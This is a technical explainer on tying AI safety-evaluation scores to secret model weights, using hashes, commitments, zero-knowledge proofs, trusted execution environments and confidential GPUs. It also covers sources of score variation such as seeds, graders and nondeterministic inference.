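# Tying AI evaluation results to model weights with trusted execution environments and cryptographic proofs

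## Why an evaluation result needs to be tied to a model

AI developers test their models for safety with evaluations. A program sends the model a set of prompts, collects the answers and computes a score, which the developer publishes. The answers depend on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and on the program that runs them. Many developers keep their weights secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the same weights. Two techniques might still let outsiders check the score. One runs the evaluation inside tamper-resistant hardware that signs a record of what it ran. The other produces a mathematical proof that a fixed but secret set of weights gave the reported answers.

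Suppose a developer reports that its closed model, one with secret weights, refused 960 of 1,000 harmful prompts, such as requests for help building a weapon or breaking into a network. A customer that wants to offer the model to the public would like to rely on that figure but has no way to check it. The customer could send harmful prompts to the developer's online service, but the service returns only text, which doesn't show which weights produced it. Some models have no public service to query. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) mentions software that screens job applications and models that governments use internally.

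The developer owns the weights. The evaluator owns or runs the test, and may be the developer. The verifier is anyone who later checks the result, in this case the customer.

### How the report can be false

The developer can invent the score. Publishing all 1,000 answers with it would not help much because, as South and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider can fake the answers too.

A developer can also run the test properly, but on a different model from the one it releases. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a company can gain by swapping models between test and launch, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best. Something similar happened with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers,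 said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

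A company can also mix up its models by accident. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists human mistakes that a check on the weights would catch, including confusing audit results and launching the wrong version. Near-copies of a model often come from quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. A score for the original may not hold for the quantized version, or the reverse.

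The evaluation code, which sends the prompts and computes the score, can also distort the result. Suppose the model refused 920 prompts and returned nothing for 40 more because the connection timed out. If the code counts blanks as refusals, it will report 960 refusals, and readers couldn't tell from the published figure that 40 of them were blanks.

A developer that knows the 1,000 prompts before the test can train its model to refuse those and little else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes a model that reached over 99% accuracy on an audit dataset known in advance and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Most leaks are probably less deliberate. Researchers who test a model through the developer's service give the developer their prompts, which it may later train on. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a survey of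 published studies, 42% of which may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The possible leaks covered about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks, or standard test sets.

The developer can also pick a favourable run from many, or the best of many versions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on LMArena's ranking and published the top scorer.

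### Why a signature is not enough

The developer could digitally sign its report. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given document, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the document afterwards, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. The developer can sign an invented figure of 960 as easily as a measured one. The signature stops a company from later denying that it published a false figure, but this helps the customer only once somebody has found out that the figure was false.

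An outside evaluator's signature on a result would mean more if the evaluator knew which weights it had tested. It usually doesn't, because it reaches the model through the developer's service. Closer access would solve this, but could expose the developer's weights to the evaluator or the evaluator's tests to the developer.

### The confidentiality problem

Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and note that governments and developers increasingly treat the security of weights as a national security matter. Evaluators also have reasons to keep their tests secret. Prompts lose most of their value as a test once they are used in training, and a test of cyberattack skills may itself contain dangerous material. When the makers of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI tested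 OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set of problems instead of the fully private one, because the problems had to pass through OpenAI's service.

Either the evaluator shows its prompts to the developer or the developer hands over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind article, describes this as the historical trade-off in high-stakes external testing. In practice, the evaluator usually shows its prompts. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. Developers can sign contracts and promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator, like the customer, still has to take the developer's word.

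Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_dev is the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_dev is the information it needs from the evaluator. P_eval and R_eval are the equivalent sets for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when P_dev ∩ R_eval and P_eval ∩ R_dev are both non-empty, meaning each side needs something the other wants to keep private. In the example, the evaluator needs to know exactly which weights it is testing, and the developer needs the 1,000 prompts to run the model on them.

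A third party that both sides trust could hold the weights and the prompts and run the test, but this may not work widely. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, argues that an organisation that knows enough to look after both sides' assets tends to operate in one of their industries, and so tends to have a conflict of interest. The customer would also have to take the third party's word for what it ran.

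### The tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits. If any bit of the file changes, so does the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a developer can identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights with one line of text.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret so that its owner cannot swap it later. The developer computes c = Commit(M; ρ) from its weights M and a random number ρ, then publishes c. Luck and colleagues require the commitment to be hiding, meaning that c leaks nothing about M, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different sets of weights. A plain hash is also binding, but anyone who guesses the file can confirm the guess by hashing it. The random number prevents this. A developer that commits before it sees the prompts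 cannot tune the committed weights to them afterwards.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that shields its memory from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Some graphics processors, the chips on which large models usually run, can now work as part of an enclave; engineers call these confidential GPUs. The protection covers any program, sound or not. *Auditor in a box*, an essay on tools for third-party audits, describes the hardware as faithfully executing whatever code it is given.

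Attestation gives outsiders evidence of what an enclave holds. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, producing the enclave's measurement. A key in the chip, which the developer does not hold, then signs the measurement together with any data the enclave attached, such as a score. *Laminator* (2024), a proposal for attested statements about models, builds on a mechanism that signs a statement only if it is true. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the key.

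A zero-knowledge proof shows that the result of a computation on secret data is correct without revealing anything else about the data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a program that decides from someone's income whether they qualify for a benefit. An applicant could prove that the program's result was yes without disclosing their income. These proofs are sound, meaning that a false statement passes verification only with negligible probability. Producing one requires no special hardware but takes far more computing than running the model.

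### The evaluation claim as a formula

With these terms the developer's report can take a precise form:

score = E(M, D, s)

M stands for the weights, E for the evaluation code, D for the test data, and s for the settings and the seed. The seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices, matters because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model with the same weights may refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next.

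For each prompt x_i, the code runs the model and sets z_i to 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score is the average, (z_1 + … + z_t)/t. Rajore and colleagues use the same formula for accuracy on a test of t questions. Here t is 1,000 and 960 of the z_i equal 1, so the score is 0.96.

An evaluation claim is a statement that identified weights, run with identified code, data and settings, produced a particular score. A verifier can know which weights, code, data and settings the claim refers to without seeing all of them.

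| Part | In the example | Who may see it | What the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Weights of the closed model | The developer | A hash or commitment |
| E | Code that sends prompts and counts refusals | Everyone, or those who approve the test | The code or its hash |
| D | The 1,000 harmful prompts | Everyone, or those who approve the test | The prompts or their hash |
| s | Settings and seed | Usually everyone | The values |
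| score | 0.96 | Everyone | The number |

Proposals differ mainly in whether they keep the test data secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a design in which only the model's parameters are secret, while the test data, the commitment and the required score are public. Schnabl and colleagues keep the test confidential as well. Their attestation binds hashes of the model, the code and the dataset to the result, so an outsider who hasn't read the test can still confirm that the evaluator used the agreed one.

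When a commitment c stands in for the weights, the developer claims to know some M and ρ such that c = Commit(M; ρ) and E(M, D, s) = 0.96. This claim is false if the score was invented, or if it came from altered code or from weights other than the committed ones, and verification should catch all three. Verification does not catch a developer that tests the committed model and then serves customers a different one. To detect that, customers need some way to match the served weights to c.

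The claim can be true even if the prompts leaked or the run was hand-picked. A model trained on the 1,000 prompts really does refuse 960 of them, and the best of many runs really took place. Even a strong proof of the equation can't rule out either problem, so the customer needs other evidence that neither occurred.

### Where the idea came from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (April 2020) that published ethics principles were not enough and that developers should make verifiable claims. They defined these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood outsiders can judge from evidence and arguments, which is a looser standard than mathematical proof. One of their ten recommendations was that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips, because enclaves then existed only on general-purpose hardware. They also noted that hardware checks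 could assure a cloud service's customers that it was not running a less powerful model than advertised.

Yupeng Zhang's cryptography group at Texas A&M University found that a company using general-purpose methods would need days or months to prove to the public what a common model could do. The group designed faster proofs for decision trees, a simple kind of model, according to Texas A&M's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021). *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) extended the idea to neural networks that classify images, and could prove a secret network's accuracy on 20 images. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) added protocols for parties that may cheat. In 2024, South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration of evaluation proofs meant for any kind of model.

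The enclave proposals came slightly later. OpenMined suggested around 2023 that an auditor and the owners of confidential assets could share an enclave, and Rajore and colleagues proposed enclaves for language-model benchmarks in March 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial later that year with staff of the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2 and test questions from a public dataset, so nothing it protected was actually secret. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the first evaluation with real secrets on both sides was the pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, which used a proprietary Gemini model and unpublished prompts.

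## Identifying exactly which weights, test and settings a result covers

A hash of the weights file identifies only the file's bytes. If the developer saves the same numbers in another format, the hash changes even though the model behaves the same, so both sides have to agree on the format. The hash also doesn't cover the program that runs the weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a paper on proofs of language-model outputs, lists the architecture (the sequence of operations that turns weights and a prompt into an answer) as a separate part of the public statement.

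### Merkle trees and polynomial commitments

Checking a single hash takes the whole file, which is awkward for anyone who needs to check only part of a model. A Merkle tree solves this. Suppose the developer cuts the weights into four pieces, w₁ to w₄. It hashes each piece, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left (‖ means joining two strings end to end):

a₁ = H(w₁), a₂ = H(w₂), a₃ = H(w₃), a₄ = H(w₄)

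b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)

root = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that w₃ belongs to the model, it hands over w₃, a₄ and b₁. The verifier hashes w₃, joins the result to a₄ and hashes again to get b₂, then hashes b₁ and b₂ together and compares the result with the published root. A different w₃ would give a different root. The developer has to supply two extra hashes if the model is split into four pieces, and only 20 if it is split into about a million.

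A zero-knowledge proof can't hand over any of the weights, so many proof systems use a polynomial commitment. The developer finds a polynomial whose values at fixed points are the weights, and commits to that. For the four weights 3, 5, 2 and 7, it could use

f(x, y) = 3 + 2x − y + 3xy

which gives f(0,0) = 3, f(1,0) = 5, f(0,1) = 2 and f(1,1) = 7. The verifier picks a random point, say (2, 3), and the developer answers 22, with a proof that the committed polynomial takes that value there. Had the developer changed the last weight from 7 to 8, the answer would be 28. Polynomials for different weights agree at very few points, so a random point almost always exposes a swap. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof system for language models, draws such points from a number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

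Sable's commitment is binding, but it does not hide the weights. Each proof reveals the encoded weights at 153 random positions, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let an outsider reconstruct every weight. Solberg built the system for models whose weights are already public, so this does them no harm. A closed model needs a hiding commitment, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes one designed for commercial services.

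### Why a hashed test needs a salt

A hash may not hide a test prompt, because people can often guess prompts, whereas nobody can guess hundreds of gigabytes of unpublished weights. Suppose the evaluator puts its prompts in a Merkle tree and later opens the third one. As in the example above, it has to hand over a₄, the hash of the fourth. The developer can then hash every harmful prompt it finds in public collections and look for a match. This would often work, since evaluators reuse public prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), for instance, took 876 harmful prompts from two public benchmarks, which a laptop could hash in a moment. An answer key is even easier to guess, because a question with options A to D has only four possible hashes.

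The evaluator can prevent this as a commitment does, by joining a long random number, called a salt, to each prompt before hashing it: a₄ = H(salt₄ ‖ prompt₄). Each prompt needs its own salt because opening one prompt reveals its salt, and a shared salt would then no longer protect the rest. A short secret system prompt needs its own salt for the same reason.

### Settings that change a score

In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to report the model version, temperature and system prompt. If another model grades the answers, ISED also asks for that model's version and instructions. Recent measurements show that these details can affect evaluation results.

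Several settings determine what the model reads. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. The chat template adds markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and the system prompt gives instructions before the user's message. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biology research prompts, tried four system prompts on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others, mainly when the system prompt stressed safety restrictions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that a safety-oriented template and system prompt together raised refusals of malicious prompts by 12.5% on average, with the weights unchanged.

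Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Larsen gave the 876 prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same label (refused, partly answered or answered) in every run. A total score can vary less than the individual answers because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, reran one model at a higher temperature, the model's score rose only from 75.47% to 75.60%.

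A token limit cuts off long answers, so its effect depends on how long the model reasons. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 lengthened its average answer to a set of competition maths problems from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. A limit of 8,000 tokens would probably leave most answers intact at the low setting but cut off many at the high one. Results also depend on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. On a test of command-line work, the choice of scaffold mattered at least as much as the effort setting.

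Safety filters are separate programs that block prompts or answers. If a filter was on during the test, some of the 960 refusals may be for prompts that never reached the model. The claim should therefore include whether a filter ran and, if so, which one.

Identifying the grader may take the most care. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the tested models' answers and the grading model fixed, and worded the grader's instructions in 12 ways. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the grader called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two grading models and found that they agreed almost perfectly on when a model had refused a harmless request (a correlation of 0.990) but much less on when it had complied with a harmful one (0.356).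 The running example depends on that second judgement, so a claim that doesn't identify the grader omits much of what produced the 960.

Developers may want to keep some settings secret, especially system prompts. Song's design covers the weights, number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts and sampling rule with one hiding commitment. Solberg's design requires the verifier to see every token the model read, so a proof that involves a hidden system prompt fails.

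### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even with all of these settings fixed and the temperature at 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding in pairs, (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4), gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010.

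The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on its workload. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe a kernel (a small program for one operation) that adds four numbers for each request. When only one request is running, the kernel splits the sum between two units of the chip and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four are running, each unit handles whole sums and adds from left to right. Servers process requests in batches, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of a result. If two tokens are nearly tied, those digits determine which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model over a different number of processors can also change its output.

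Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced most of the nondeterminism to batch size. The lab found that an identical batch gives identical results, although many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

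The effect on a total score can be small. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school maths problems through another Qwen model at three levels of server load. The model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Refusals may be less stable. At temperature 0, Larsen still saw labels change between runs on 5% to 12% of prompts, though the grader caused some of those changes.

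Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the kernels were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% with the kernels built into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The slowdown can also affect other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 by 56%.

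Newer methods cause less slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad the batch to a constant size while the model writes its answers, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two common programs. A developer might reject even a small slowdown for its public service, but it could easily accept a single run of 1,000 prompts taking twice as long.

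Both groups promise identical output only on the same hardware and software, with the same number format and the same split across processors. To rerun the test and compare answers exactly, a verifier therefore needs those details in the claim. An enclave signs a record of what happened, so it can attest to a run that nobody could repeat. Zero-knowledge proofs usually avoid the problem by using an integer version of the model.

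### Who should choose the seed

LMSYS's software accepts a seed with each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer even above temperature 0. Outside testers can't count on this with commercial services. For example, *ToolFailBench* could not set a seed on Anthropic's service.

A developer that chooses the seed can search for one that gives a favorable result. Suppose the model always refuses 900 of the 1,000 prompts and refuses each of the other 100 half the time. It will refuse 950 on average, but about 2.8% of seeds will produce 960 or more refusals. A developer that tries 100 seeds in private has a 94% chance of finding at least one such seed.

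Someone else should therefore supply the randomness, after the developer has committed to the weights. In Solberg's design the client picks a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and both sides compute

seed = SHA-256("seed" ‖ nonce ‖ C_W ‖ SHA-256(prompt) ‖ settings)

where C_W is the weight commitment. If the developer knew the nonce before committing, it could alter a few unimportant weights again and again until C_W gave a seed it liked. Solberg notes that a server could also turn requests away until a favourable nonce arrives. Clients can count how often this happens, or withhold the nonce until the server has bound itself to answer.

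Letting the evaluator choose the seed doesn't help if the evaluator is the developer or wants to please it. The two can instead generate the seed together. The developer commits to a random number, the evaluator publishes its own, the developer opens its commitment, and the seed is a hash of both numbers. Neither side can then bias the seed alone, although the developer can still abandon the run once it knows the seed. Song also combines a number from each side, but accepts that a provider may search for a favourable one. Making the provider commit first would prevent that.

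### A complete claim

Here is how the claim for the running example might look, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hiding commitment 7f3a…c2 | The commitment |
| Model program | Architecture and serving software, 16-bit numbers | Hashes and number format |
| Hardware | Four H100 processors, model split across all four, batch-invariant kernels | Everything |
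| Tokenizer and chat template | The files used in the run | Hashes |
| System prompt | The developer's standard instructions | Salted hash |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, one answer per prompt | Everything |
| Token limit | 4,096 per answer; the grader reads cut-off answers as they stand | Everything |
| Tools | None | Everything |
| Safety filters | Off | Everything |
| Test data | 1,000 harmful prompts | Root of a salted Merkle tree |
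| Evaluation code | Retries failed connections; a blank never counts as a refusal | The code |
| Grader | An open-weight model at temperature 0, with its instructions | Hashes of both |
| Seed | Hash of the developer's number, the evaluator's number and all the fields above | Both numbers and the seed |
| Answers | 1,000 answers | Root of a salted Merkle tree |
| Result | 960 refusals, 38 other answers, 2 blanks; score 0.96 | Everything |

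The developer can represent the whole claim as one 256-bit value by writing what the verifier sees in a fixed order and hashing it. An enclave can attach this value to an attestation, and a zero-knowledge proof can include it in the statement being proved.

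## How an enclave attests to the program it ran

The hardware signs any value that a program in the enclave passes to it. Before relying on the 960, the customer therefore has to verify that genuine hardware signed the attestation and that the enclave ran the agreed evaluation code.

Enclaves big enough for a language model are usually confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system. The software that runs virtual machines, called a hypervisor, can normally read their memory. A confidential virtual machine's memory is encrypted, like any enclave's, so the hypervisor can't read it.

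### One attestation, step by step

The machine's operator starts the virtual machine from an image, which contains the firmware (the first software to run), the operating system and the evaluation code. The processor hashes the firmware before running it. Each program then hashes the next one before starting it, and the hardware folds every hash into a measurement register, which starts as a string of zeros, r₀:

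r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ H(firmware))

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(operating system))

r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ H(evaluation code))

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a chosen value. If the operator swaps in a modified operating system, that system's hash is already in r₂ by the time it runs, and the system has no practical way to remove the hash.

Once the evaluation code is running, it generates a key pair. The private key stays in the enclave's memory, and outsiders can use the public key to encrypt weights or prompts that only this program can decrypt. The operator controls the network, however, and could substitute its own public key. To prevent this, the program obtains a hardware signature covering both its public key and the measurement.

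The verifier sends a nonce. The program computes H(nonce ‖ public key) and gives the result to the hardware, which produces a report containing the hash, the measurement registers, the firmware versions and a flag for whether debugging is on. The hardware signs the report with its attestation key. Without the nonce, the operator could answer with an old report made when the machine was running different software.

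The signature shows only that some key signed the report, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A chain of certificates connects that key to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for a lower key, which signs one for the next, down to the key of this chip.

The verifier then works through the following checks:

1. Follow the certificates up to its own copy of the manufacturer's root certificate, and ask the manufacturer whether it has revoked any of them.
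2. Check the signature on the report.
3. Recompute H(nonce ‖ public key) and compare it with the value in the report.
4. Confirm that debugging is off and that the firmware versions have no known security holes.
5. Compare the measurement with the expected one for the agreed evaluation code.

No one should send secrets, such as model weights or prompts, to the enclave until the last check passes, because before then nobody has confirmed what software it is running. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a private chat service on an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and found that attestation added only two to six seconds at the start of each chat.

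### Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Intel's server processors support confidential virtual machines through TDX, and AMD's do so through SEV-SNP. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers Nitro Enclaves, which rely on AWS's own hypervisor and on separate circuit boards called Nitro cards.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AWS Nitro Enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is isolated | A virtual machine with encrypted memory | A virtual machine with encrypted memory | A virtual machine with its own processor cores and memory, split off from a rented server |
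| What is measured | The initial image, plus four registers that software extends during boot | The initial memory contents; firmware in them can check later stages | The whole image file, in registers PCR0 to PCR2 |
| Who must be trusted | Intel | AMD | Amazon, as designer and operator |
| Works with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Yes | Yes | No |

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro's trust model as slightly weaker because the trusted parts sit outside the main processor. A developer that rents a Nitro enclave can prove to the customer that its own staff couldn't interfere, but both have to trust Amazon. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the chip maker usually doesn't operate the machine, so the operator would need its help or a flaw in the chip to forge a result.

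Trusting Intel or AMD includes trusting them to protect their keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a hardware key could produce valid reports for any program without owning the chip. A customer checking a refusal score may accept this risk, but governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty would find it harder to accept, especially if the chip maker is based in one of their countries.

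None of the three guarantees that a run will finish, because the hypervisor can still pause or stop the enclave.

### How a GPU joins the enclave

GPUs sit outside the processor's encrypted memory, so the weights and prompts must reach them over PCIe, a connection the operator can tap. NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but published few details. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the design from messages intercepted between the H100 and its driver, the software through which the virtual machine controls the GPU.

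At startup, the driver and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot learn even by reading every message. They derive separate keys from this secret for different channels and for each direction of traffic.

The virtual machine must also confirm that it is connected to a real GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and this key certifies the GPU's attestation key. Some of the five certificates in the chain come from the driver, so the checking software uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then requests the GPU's signed report, which has 64 records containing hashes of firmware and settings. The software compares these records with signed lists of the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes for each version. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper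 GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs can run on the GPU only after this attestation succeeds.

In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the virtual machine checks the GPU's identity, but the GPU doesn't require a certificate from the virtual machine. The outside verifier checks the virtual machine instead, using the processor's report to identify the program inside it. The verifier can then read that program's source code to confirm that it rejects any GPU that fails the check. A system may also forward the GPU's evidence to the verifier. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential services across many machines, puts this evidence in a combined report and checks it alongside the processor's measurement.

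The GPU's report describes the GPU's firmware and configuration. It doesn't identify the model, so two GPUs running different weights can produce the same measurements.

After startup, all data between the processor and the GPU goes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The sender encrypts the data with AES-GCM, a standard cipher, and places it in the buffer. The receiver copies it out and decrypts it inside protected memory. The cipher adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the data, and both sides keep a message counter, so a repeated message fails to decrypt.

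The H100 uses a firewall to block outside access to its memory, which is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues tested part of this protection by reading the whole address space through which a host normally reaches the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, 99.78% of reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not explained what all of them do. The team also found unencrypted metadata in some of the traffic, such as the positions of commands in a queue.

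### Models that need several GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) treated this exchange as a limit of the technology because the H100 leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. To communicate securely, the GPUs had to send data through the host instead. At the time, no cloud provider offered the newer B100 in confidential mode.

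Hopper still has no NVLink encryption. Its "Protected PCIe" mode instead assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode covers the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Someone who tapped the links inside the server could read the data sent over them.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink and supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, but the software arrived after the hardware. Driver 580 supported only one B200 per virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's release notes. A user later confirmed in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight worked with driver 590.

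By mid-2026, two groups had published measurements. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters (weights) on eight B200s. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the eight could hold a trillion 8-bit parameters with over 400 gigabytes to spare. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential virtual machines side by side in one server, each with its own pair of B300s. In a test of one such pair, the GPUs exchanged 510 gigabytes per second.

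Yin and Wang also found that a customer can attest the virtual machine and the GPUs but not the Fabric Manager or its routing tables. The Fabric Manager is a program on the host that sets up the NVLink switches and decides where traffic can go. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable, but correct routing still depends on the operator.

NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. It encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the platform also provides hardware attestation.

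### How much slower the model runs

NVIDIA says models run at up to 98% of normal speed on its confidential GPUs. Independent results range from almost no slowdown to a slowdown of more than a third, depending on the model and software.

| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SEV-SNP | 3 billion parameters | 4–16 | 28.5% | Biderman and colleagues |
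| H100, SEV-SNP | 8 billion | 4–16 | 4.6% | Biderman and colleagues |
| H100, SEV-SNP | 32 billion | Average over 1–128 | 0.3% | Biderman and colleagues |
| B300, TDX | Qwen3.6, 27 billion, default settings | 128 | 21% | Yin and Wang |
| B200, TDX | Qwen3, 8 billion, standard software | 16–64 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200, TDX | Qwen2.5, 72 billion, modified software | 1–32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
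| Four B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The extra time goes into communication with the CPU. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to start a kernel normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Each step of generating tokens with a 9-billion-parameter model took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. Each step starts about 185 kernels, and the extra 12 or so microseconds per start account for almost all of the difference.

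This overhead is roughly fixed for each step, so it matters less for large models, whose steps take longer. Software can reduce it by bundling many kernels into one command. In a synthetic test, bundling cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 to 1.04 times the normal time.

Some of the loss comes from how serving programs copy tokens out of the GPU. They usually copy the previous tokens while the GPU computes the next ones, but in confidential mode the copy holds up the program. When Yin and Wang turned this overlap off with a single setting, the 27-billion-parameter model's output rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. NVLink encryption also slows models that run on several GPUs, which is probably why eight B200s lost more speed than four.

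The slowdown is tolerable for a single evaluation run, as it is with batch-invariant kernels. Suppose all 1,000 answers in the running example reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured for the 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests, the model's worst case, the run would take about ten minutes instead of six. Loading the weights can add several more minutes. In Yin and Wang's tests, a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load with a standard loader, but they cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential GPUs.

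### Linking the measurement to source code

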